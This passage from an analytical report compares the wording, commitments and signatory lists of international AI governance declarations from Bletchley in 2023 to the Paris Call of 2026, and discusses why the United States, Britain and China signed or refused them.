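The New Delhi declaration describes no harm from AI beyond AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. One phrase resembles the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. The New Delhi declaration notes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and dropping the urgency. The similarity may be coincidental, but if the New Delhi wording was adapted from Bletchley's, the changes weakened it.

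The BRICS statement lists many more harms than either the Paris or New Delhi text, including lost jobs, biased systems, fake videos, fraud, cyberattacks, the misuse of copyrighted work, and students who rely on AI too much to think for themselves. The leaders also warned that the growing number of governance initiatives, presumably including the summits, could worsen existing inequalities and further weaken the legitimacy of global digital governance.

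The BRICS declaration is also the only one to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. BRICS leaders asked for a "prudent approach", warning that "if concentrated in the hands of a few actors, AGI could exacerbate inequalities" and make other countries dependent on foreign technology. They did not mention the possibility that worries most safety researchers, which is that nobody will control AGI.

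The Chinese plan opens by citing both "unprecedented opportunities" and "unprecedented risks and challenges", and gives one of its thirteen points to safety. That point mostly covers general risk assessment and management, with a sentence each on data security and on tracing AI services to prevent misuse. It has no passage on weapons or on models that evade oversight. Another Chinese plan followed in July 2026, with measures including better data, more access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

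### Who is supposed to act

The Bletchley declaration places the heaviest responsibility on the companies that build frontier models. The Seoul statement assigns some of it to governments, which recognise their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" in their own countries and to promote outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. The New Delhi declaration's passage on security focuses again on industry and its "voluntary measures", though it also mentions "appropriate policy frameworks".

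The next table also includes the two calls from autumn 2026. The Call for Control raises the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that supporters of the Paris Call pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents.

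| Text | Who is to act on safety | Main verbs on safety | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Frontier developers, with governments cooperating | Affirm, resolve | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul leaders | Governments and their safety institutes | Support, strive | The summit in France |
| Seoul ministers | Governments, with companies and researchers | Recognise, plan | Proposals on thresholds before the summit in France |
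| Paris statement | The signatories together | Commend, note, will keep | Several conferences, and a UN panel and dialogue |
| New Delhi | Industry, within national policy | Recognise, note | None named |
| BRICS | Governments, with the UN at the centre | Reaffirm, will prioritise | The UN panel and dialogue |
| Chinese plan | "All parties" | Need to, call on | The UN panel and dialogue |
| Call for Control | Companies, governments and UN members | Call for | A possible oversight body |
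| Paris Call | Governments and developers | Agree, commit | Shared warnings of incidents |

In their Seoul statement, the ministers used "committed" four times: twice for access to AI resources, once for education and once for promoting advances in AI. All four uses are in the sections on innovation and inclusivity. In the section on safety, they encouraged, recognised, acknowledged, affirmed and planned. The statement has the most detailed account of frontier risk, but judging roughly by the verbs, its firmest promises are about innovation and inclusivity.

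### What the strongest safety sentences promise

Only one sentence in the seven texts gives governments a task on frontier risk and a date for it. The Seoul ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the February 2025 summit in France. They aimed only to develop proposals for consideration, so a government could satisfy the sentence by helping to write a paper that nobody adopted. Still, anyone could check at the summit whether the proposals existed.

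The British hosts described the same sentence in stronger terms. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announces that "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks", but the original sentence uses a different verb from "commit".

The strongest promise in the Bletchley Declaration follows its description of catastrophic harm. The governments resolved to strengthen their cooperation on frontier risks in order "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". "Resolve" is a firm verb, and identifying and understanding risks takes real work, but "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether to act at all. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety. That promise is easier to check because outsiders can see whether the network exists.

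The leaders in Seoul supported "existing and ongoing efforts" among themselves to create or expand safety institutes. These institutes matter, but the participants were already doing this work, so the commitment required almost nothing new and had little depth as Downs and colleagues define it. The leaders also said they would strive to build networks between the institutes, which may add a little depth.

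In the Paris statement, the signatories wrote that "we will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They promised to act but gave no method or date, so a government that had taken one step against online disinformation could claim to be keeping the promise. They also reaffirmed a firmer commitment to start a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, though the panel's subject is AI in general.

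Signatories would have no difficulty keeping to the New Delhi declaration. Its main sentence on the danger reads in part, "we recognize the importance of security in AI systems". The governments also recognised industry's voluntary measures in that sentence, and then the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Use of the commons is voluntary, but it could help a country with few specialists of its own.

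The BRICS leaders promised to "prioritize human supervision, transparency in AI decision-making, and effective accountability mechanisms", but did not say what these would take priority over. Elsewhere they called for independent audits for bias and discrimination. Audits with a broader scope would be a serious demand on frontier developers.

The Chinese plan calls on countries to "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", assess risks, set different rules for different levels of risk, share information and respond to emergencies. These measures give a regulator more practical steps than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. However, the plan's wording, "we need to", doesn't specify who should act, and the plan is a conference's proposal to the world, so no state promised to carry it out.

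### Counting the words

Word counts are a cruder way to compare the texts, but a reader's sympathies affect them less. The counts below cover the body of each adopted text in English, including bold sentences that open a paragraph but not titles, separate section headings, annexes or lists of signatories. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based". Text lengths are approximate. "Frontier" is counted because "risk" can refer to almost anything.

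| Text | Length in words | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Voluntary" | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,100 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Seoul leaders | 650 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul ministers | 1,600 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 13 |
| Paris | 750 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| New Delhi | 850 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| BRICS | 2,100 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese plan | 1,400 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

"Risk" appears about 16 times per thousand words in the Bletchley text and 14 times in the ministers' statement, but only about once in the Paris statement. The BRICS and Chinese texts come in between, at roughly five and four. The change is sharper for "frontier", which disappears from the summit texts after Seoul. The Chinese plan uses the word once, to call AI a new frontier in human development.

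The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "safe". Neither did a draft dated 10 February 2026, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, so the words were not removed in the last week before the summit.

None of the seven texts is binding, yet the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration and only once in the other six combined. In New Delhi, it mostly describes the accompanying charters, platforms and guidelines that the governments noted or recognised, which also create no legal duties.

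### What larger studies have found

Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, applied similar methods to a much bigger collection of 47 international documents on AI, ranging from declarations to industry standards and a few laws, with the newest from 2024. They used software to find words that were unusually common compared with a large collection of everyday American English, then read those words in context. They grouped the principles under headings from an earlier review of AI ethics. Safety was the most frequent principle, ahead of human-centred AI and fairness.

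The safety group behind that result is very wide, so the result is less encouraging for anyone worried about frontier AI than it may look. The group's nine search terms, which include "secure", "protect", "protection" and "integrity", appear 2,410 times in total. The words that most often accompany "protection" are "data", "privacy", "personal" and "consumer", so a good part of the total is about privacy, which Qiu and Cheng also count as a separate principle. Searching the body of the New Delhi declaration for the same terms would give three matches, all "secure" or "security", although the word "safety" never appears.

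In a closer reading, they found that "safety" usually refers to accidents and the internal working of a system, and occurs most often in technical standards. "Security" concerns outside attack, and the word most strongly associated with it is "national". They also noticed that drafters prefer nouns such as "protection" and "prevention" to the verbs "protect" and "prevent". A noun can make a task sound finished, and it lets the writer leave out who has to do it. For example, New Delhi's phrase "importance of security in AI systems" omits who should secure them.

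Qiu and Cheng accept that their rankings have limits, because the principles are unevenly spread across the documents and the same term can mean different things in different contexts. They argue that this vagueness helps parties agree on a text but also makes the text harder to enforce.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study with more careful coding. It examines how international bodies define success in AI, using 13 documents from 2018 to 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand. Software then grouped sentences from all 13 into topics, which a lawyer and a computer scientist labelled. The team identified 157 distinct concepts and sorted them into ten themes. They found gaps in accountability for AI along the chain from developers to users, and concluded that international bodies need to move beyond general principles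 towards better coordination.

Golpayegani and colleagues chose 13 formal policies, guidelines and regulations from major international bodies. Eight of the documents come from the European Union, and none is a summit declaration. Summits have no permanent secretariat and publish no such guidelines, so the collection omits the texts in which heads of government discussed catastrophic risk. Neither study can show how the language changed between Bletchley and New Delhi.

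### When counts mislead

Seoul is the clearest example of why a single text can mislead. The leaders put the broad political message in their declaration and the technical material in other documents. Their declaration uses "risk" only 4 times, while the next day's ministerial statement uses it 22 times. Comparing the leaders' declaration only with the Bletchley Declaration, which uses the word 18 times, could suggest that governments had lost interest within six months. The counts also leave out the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders annexed.

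Some of the counted words have little to do with danger. Two of the four instances of "risk" in the leaders' declaration are in "risk-based", which describes regulation that is stricter where more could go wrong. The ministers' 20 instances of "safety" include "social safety nets". The 11 instances of "safety" in the Chinese plan partly reflect a translator's choices, because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security.

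A short text can also require a lot of its signatories, even if it contains none of the four words in the table. Governments could sign a single sentence, such as "We will prohibit the release of any model that fails our joint tests," and that would commit them to more than all seven texts combined. A long text could use the word "risk" many times without committing them to anything.

Division of labour is also a possible defence of the Paris statement. eTrade for all argues that the summit brought clarity to the debate and rebalanced the discussion of risk, even though the statement looked modest beside those of Bletchley and Seoul. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* finds in the text common concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusion and, above all, the future of work. These subjects deserve a summit, but the defence works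 only if somebody was still dealing with the subjects the statement left out.

According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the summit series began with three ambitions: to strengthen the science of frontier risk, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on risks that cross borders. In Paris, the signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also backed a UN panel that might take on some of the science. But they did not mention thresholds or the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, although the ministers in Seoul had looked forward to the report's publication in time for the Paris summit.

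The defence is weaker for the New Delhi declaration, which refers to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming one and mentions neither the earlier summits nor the UN. The governments may have been content to leave frontier risk to their safety institutes or to another forum, but the declaration does not indicate which.

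## Who signed which text

The number of signatories grew from 28 states for the Bletchley declaration to almost 90 for the New Delhi declaration, while the summits' wording on frontier AI weakened. Diluting the text to attract more signatories would produce this pattern, but the totals don't show which states joined or left, and sources disagree about the totals for several of the texts.

### Settling the counts

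Sources disagree on signatory counts mostly because hosts add names after an event and some sources count organisations as countries. The table separates states from other signatories and gives a date for each list.

| Text | Date of list | States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 | EU |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 | EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 | EU |
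| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission |
| New Delhi declaration | 21 February 2026 | 86 (inferred) | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 20 | President of the European Commission |
| Paris Call | 10 November 2026 | 9 | Nine companies |

The signatories of the early texts are fairly easy to confirm. AI Democratic Governance's *Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an entry in an online database, lists 28 countries, which is correct for the summit. New Zealand joined later, making 29. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* matches the official list for the Seoul ministerial statement.

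The reported number of signatories to the Paris statement ranges from 58 to 61. The summit's list has 58 states, including the Vatican, and adding the two organisations makes 60. The figure of 61 could include a late signatory or be a counting error.

The New Delhi figures are harder to reconcile. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls all 88 endorsers countries, but also mentions the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as signatories. If the 88 include both, 86 are states. Other reports give 89, and Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, later gave 91 "countries and international organisations". At most 89 of those 91 can be states, so "91 countries" is wrong. The growth from 88 to 91 is probably real, since hosts commonly accept late endorsements.

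The Call for Control also grew quickly. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) announced 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The 22 included Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as President of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 25 September the number of countries had reached 26, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a report in the Turkish-language outlet Perspektif.

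The official count of states that signed the Paris Call went from six to nine within a day, and nine is the better figure. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 9 November, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and notes that the list was still being updated. Government.nl added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom the next morning. Press reports that evening still used the count of six, including Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

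The Canadian list also has ten companies and four civil society groups, while the Dutch list has no civil society groups and only nine companies, leaving out the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the Dutch copy adds verification, so governments may have signed slightly different versions.

### The matrix

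The next table shows which texts eleven countries and the EU signed, based on the lists dated above. "Leaders" and "Ministers" refer to the two Seoul texts, and "Control" refers to the Call for Control. ThePrint names only 14 of the states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Kenya and South Africa are not among those 14, so their entries for that declaration remain open.

| | Bletchley | Leaders | Ministers | Paris statement | New Delhi | Control | Paris Call |
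|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
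| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | No |
| South Africa | No | No | No | Yes | Open | Yes | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The column for the Call for Control shows who had signed at its launch. Six more countries joined between then and 25 September. The United States and China were not among them, but South Korea or Brazil, for example, could be. The EU's "yes" in that column refers to von der Leyen's signature.

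Canada is the only one of the twelve on all seven lists. Only two texts have both the United States and China as signatories: Bletchley, which addresses catastrophic harm, and New Delhi, which does not.

China's absence from the Seoul leaders' text means little, since the signatories were the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. Its absence from the ministers' statement, the text that dealt most closely with frontier risk, is more informative. South Korea's presidential office had said that China would send a representative to the ministers' meeting, so a missing invitation doesn't explain why China didn't sign.

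OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although the United States did not. Their signatures give the text some reach into American AI development that its nine signatory states could not provide. Neither version of the signatory list includes Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

### How far the two calls overlap

The Call for Control and the Paris Call came seven weeks apart, and both express concern about loss of control. One way to compare their supporters is to divide the number of states that signed both by the number that signed at least one. The result ranges from zero, if no state signed both, to 100 percent, if the same states signed each.

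Ideally both lists would be from the same day. The list of names published by the President of the Republic of Finland dates from the Call's launch, however, so the fairest match is the Paris Call's own first list. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both:

5 ÷ (20 + 6 − 5) = 5 ÷ 21 ≈ 24 percent

With the nine states on the Dutch list, the overlap is 5 ÷ 24, or about 21 percent. The six countries that joined the Call by 25 September could raise or lower it. If none of them signed the Paris Call, the overlap is 5 ÷ 30, or 17 percent. If they included France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, it is 9 ÷ 26, or 35 percent. Any further signatures before November would change the figure, but a real same-day comparison using 26 countries would fall between 17 and 35 percent.

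These percentages look low mainly because one list is much longer than the other. Even if all 6 names on the shorter list were among the 20 on the longer one, the overlap would be only 30 percent. The Paris Call began with a small part of the coalition behind the Call for Control. Five of the first six governments listed had already backed the Call for Control, and the sixth, France, was the host.

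The Dutch list includes some states that the Call lacked at its launch, among them Japan and the United Kingdom. Both have substantial AI industries and their own safety institutes, so their signatures matter more for testing frontier models than the percentage suggests. But 15 of the Call's 20 original states, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, are missing from the Dutch list. The calculation counts every state equally, so it doesn't measure whether this change in membership made the coalition more useful.

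### Security texts and the military summits

None of the seven texts is mainly about security. The closest equivalent from the same period is a set of guidelines on secure AI development that cybersecurity agencies published in late November 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to techyes' *International agreement on ai safety gains signatures from 18 countries* (2023), the 20-page document gives companies general recommendations, such as protecting data from tampering and vetting software suppliers. The 18 countries included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China, which had just joined both of them in the Bletchley declaration.

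China may never have had the chance to sign. The British and American agencies that led the work worked with partner agencies, and cybersecurity agencies don't usually draft advice with a country they suspect of hacking them. China's absence therefore may not show that a security frame excludes it.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a longer record. They concern armed forces' own use of AI, which is outside the security frame, but their record can still be used to test the broader claim that texts about security attract a stable group of states.

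| REAIM summit | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The group of signatories changed from summit to summit. In The Hague, governments endorsed a modest call to action on responsible military use of AI. China did not endorse the more practical "blueprint for action" that followed in Seoul. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States joined China in not signing. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

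The list of signatories shrank while the subject stayed the same, so the subject alone can't explain who signed. More demanding commitments could explain part of the decline. The text from A Coruña affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. These promises are soft, but a defence ministry could still find them inconvenient. The American withdrawal also followed a change of president, so it is hard to tell whether Washington objected to the text or to this kind of diplomacy.

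### Do frames select signatories?

If the way a declaration defines the problem determines which states sign it, the signatories should change when the definition changes and otherwise stay the same. The best tests compare texts that are close in time, because governments and their policies have had less time to change.

The A Coruña and New Delhi declarations are the strongest evidence for the claim. They came about two weeks apart in February 2026, and both summits drew many countries. The United States and China refused to sign the A Coruña declaration, which was about controlling military AI, and then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was about sharing the benefits of AI. The same American administration made both choices. Britain, Canada, France and South Korea signed both texts, so the change of subject mattered only to some states.

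The New Delhi declaration and the Call for Control, issued seven months apart, show a similar contrast. The United States, China and India endorsed the New Delhi declaration but had not signed the Call for Control when it appeared. Neither had France, Japan or the United Kingdom, as Stanciuc reported in September.

Other pairs count against the claim. The United States and the United Kingdom both refused the Paris statement of 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Inclusion is the main frame of both texts, so a change of main frame can't explain why the two countries changed their answers.

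At the Paris summit in 2025, Britain joined a French-led coalition on sustainable AI but refused to sign the summit's main statement, which also covered sustainability. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* lists Britain as a participant, alongside countries such as Chile, France, Germany, Kenya and South Korea. Britain evidently had no general objection to discussing AI's use of energy.

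*Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain was also missing from the Call for Control in September 2026. Britain signed the Paris Call seven weeks later. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Before November, anyone judging countries' beliefs by their signatures would have concluded that Britain was not worried about loss of control.

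How much a declaration requires explains whether the United States and China signed it about as well as how it frames AI risk. Both accepted the Bletchley declaration, which described catastrophic harm but required little. China did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, which set out plans for work on risk thresholds, and neither country joined the more demanding Call for Control. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, which required almost nothing.

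Separating the two explanations would require an inclusion text that obliged its signatories to give up something substantial, such as a fixed contribution of computing power to poorer countries. None of the seven texts does that. If the United States and China signed such a text but refused a weak statement on loss of control, the frame would be the better explanation. Depth would be the better explanation if they refused the inclusion text.

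### What else could explain the lists

The most obvious alternative explanation is the change of American administration in January 2025. The United States signed all three texts in the matrix that predate the change and one of the four since. But the new administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it doesn't reject every multilateral text. The change also can't explain why China was missing from the Seoul ministers' list eight months earlier.

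Signing can also commit a government to so little that it is hardly evidence of policy. The day before the New Delhi summit adopted its declaration, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told an audience there, "we totally reject global governance of AI", as ThePrint reported. The United States still endorsed the declaration, whose voluntary, nonbinding wording contained little for Kratsios to reject. An endorsement like this shows that a government could tolerate a text. A refusal is stronger evidence, because a government that refuses attracts attention and may annoy the host.

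Hosts and sponsors also influence the lists. France signed the call it organised but was missing from the one Norway and Finland launched. Six of the 20 states on the launch list of the Call for Control are Nordic or Baltic, which probably reflects its two sponsors' contacts as well as their neighbours' views on AI. European governments also tend to act together. All 27 EU members signed the Paris statement, making up almost half of its 58 states, and their signatures are not 27 independent judgements about how it frames AI risk.

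Whether a state was invited matters most for texts with few signatories. A matrix records the same "no" for South Africa at Bletchley and the United States in Paris. But the Bletchley list names the countries represented at the summit, and South Africa wasn't there, whereas the United States sent its vice president to Paris and refused to sign. Counting only the states known to have been offered a text would be fairer, but organisers seldom publish whom they asked.

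The lists are more useful for following individual states from one text to the next. Ten of the 20 states that launched the Call for Control had not joined the original Bletchley declaration. At least seven of those ten (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Norway and South Africa) had signed the broad Paris statement in 2025. This is the order we would expect if commitments harden over time. But the Paris statement may have played no part in their decision to launch the Call, since AI systems became much more capable in the nineteen months between the two texts. Still, signing a text that left out frontier risk did not stop these governments from later demanding mandatory tests of frontier models.

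## What each coalition gains

Signature lists show which governments signed but not why. Officials give reasons, but they choose them for an audience. Readers can test a reason by checking whether it also fits how the same government responded to the next declaration. They can also ask what the government gained, such as investment, customers or influence, and whether it did anything that its own interests would not explain.

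### The United States

Vance (2025) opened his speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. He wanted AI to stay free of ideological bias and to create jobs. He complained about two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on privacy, and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

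The speech explains the administration's general view but not its objection to the Paris statement, which reports partly explain. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cited a report in The Times that Washington had demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the same three objections, possibly from the same report.

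Comparing the New Delhi declaration with the Paris one helps to show which of these objections mattered. Neither mentions existential risk and both mention AI's demand for energy, but only the Paris signatories gave the UN a role, by backing a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) criticised that dialogue by name for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and argued that AI governance "must be local". The New Delhi declaration was easy to reconcile with this position because it invoked national sovereignty, described most of its initiatives as voluntary and left out the UN. The Paris declaration's wording on gender equality and diversity may also have mattered.

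Kratsios used the summit to sell American technology. He announced financing from several US agencies to help developing countries import the American "AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that work together. Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills would help them use it. The delegation included an under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, which Nolan called a boon for the United States. But India joined through a separate agreement, and might have done so whatever Washington thought of the declaration.

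Commercial interest explains the American refusal in Paris less well. Signing the statement would have cost American companies nothing, and refusing it let China appear more cooperative. Conviction or domestic politics seems a better explanation. The administration does not reject all rules. Vance acknowledged that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) quotes approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Brookings points out that Kratsios described regulatory frameworks as a necessity in the same speech in which he rejected global governance. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that, after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance.

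### The United Kingdom

Britain gained a leading role in a field where it had expertise by hosting the Bletchley summit, so its refusal to sign the Paris declaration fifteen months later was a surprise. Lord Vallance, a science minister, told Parliament that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security (Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Five months later another minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same two reasons in almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross (2025)).

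The British government never publicly identified a sentence it could not accept. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, told MLex only that Britain "didn't quite agree with" parts of the declaration. A British source quoted by PYMNTS said the country had been unable to amend specific language. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

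Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington when it did not sign. A Labour MP told The Guardian that the country had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The law firm Pinsent Masons connected the decision to Britain's hopes of better trade relations with the Trump administration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* treats it as part of a wider policy shift that also included the indefinite delay of a promised AI bill. A Downing Street spokesman denied following the US, saying "This isn't about the US" in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, and another statement said the government was "not aware of the US reasons".

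Britain's later conduct only partly fits its stated reasons. The New Delhi declaration names no body to govern AI and covers national security less fully than Britain had demanded a year earlier. By the standard it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused this text too, but it signed, as did the United States. The two countries made the same choice on six of the seven texts in the signature matrix. This is weaker evidence that Britain deferred to the United States than it seems, because South Korea also matched the United States on six of the seven and yet signed in Paris, so the suspicion of deference rests mostly on Britain's refusal there.

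There is also evidence that Britain's concern about security was sincere. It signed a separate statement on cybersecurity in Paris, and in November 2026, under a different prime minister, it joined the Paris Call without the United States.

It is hard to see what Britain gained from its refusal. On the day it became public, the BBC also reported new American tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

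### China

Signing the statement made China look cooperative on the day the United States refused. China's representative in Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the benefits of AI. He also promoted the governance initiative that President Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). Vance warned the room about partnering with authoritarian regimes while Zhang sat yards away, according to Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

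A more tangible gain came in July 2026, when governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, of which 29, including China, were founders. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and a council of members will make decisions. Its priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. But it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes. This is awkward for China, whose government says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance.

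WAICO could help Chinese companies as well as Chinese diplomats. Ng and Chan report that China's open models, which anyone can download and run, appeal to developing countries and often cost less than American ones. In his Shanghai speech, Xi also attacked the "overstretching" of national security. China has long made this complaint, and American restrictions now keep some of the most advanced technology out of the country. Language about inclusion therefore supports China's case against those restrictions. SESEC leaves open whether members will get real pluralism or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

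China's promises to other countries are fairly modest. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. If these went only to the other 36 members of WAICO, each would get about 28 a year. He also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese early-warning weather tool. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, puts more weight on WAICO giving the Global South a stronger voice, which will depend on how the council works.

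Some Chinese conduct does not look purely self-interested. Open models give China less leverage than a service it could switch off, because people who have downloaded one can keep using it without the developer's permission. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, defended open models in Paris as a way to find and fix safety flaws quickly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse them, but accepted that open designs make problems easier to identify (Fu, in *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*). WAICO membership has not stopped states from supporting tougher texts either. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are members and were among the first to sign the Call for Control.

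### What the hosts announced

A summit lets its host promote its economy as well as a declaration. Bletchley was capped at about 100 people, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants. CSIS explains that the larger format made consensus harder but helped France attract interest and investment. President Macron announced in his speech, published by Vie publique, that the summit had confirmed 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI.

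Some of the 109 billion euros that Macron announced was public money or had been pledged earlier. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* describes "intentions" by the Canadian investor Brookfield and financing from the United Arab Emirates that "might" total 50 billion euros. McKay's *France Announces €109 Billion AI Investment Package to Compete with US* includes 10 billion euros from Bpifrance, a state bank. Stargardter's list for Reuters includes money that Amazon had pledged the previous May.

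India claimed a larger sum, but its figure varied more. On the second day of the New Delhi summit, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped for as much as $200 billion over the next few years (Roy, *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*, 2026). By the end of the week, the figure was over $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). Nolan reported that Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion within two years.

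| Host | Investor | Amount | What kind of promise it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | Financing over several years |
| France | Brookfield | €20 billion | Statement of intent |
| France | Bpifrance | €10 billion | Public money |
| France | Fluidstack | €10 billion in a first phase | Memorandum of understanding |
| France | Amazon | Over €1.2 billion | Pledged in May 2024 |
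| India | Google, Microsoft and Amazon | $67.5 billion | Plans announced before the summit |
| India | Reliance | $110 billion | Pledge over seven years |
| India | Adani | $100 billion | Pledge running to 2035 |
| India | Blackstone | $0.6 billion | Share purchase in an AI start-up |

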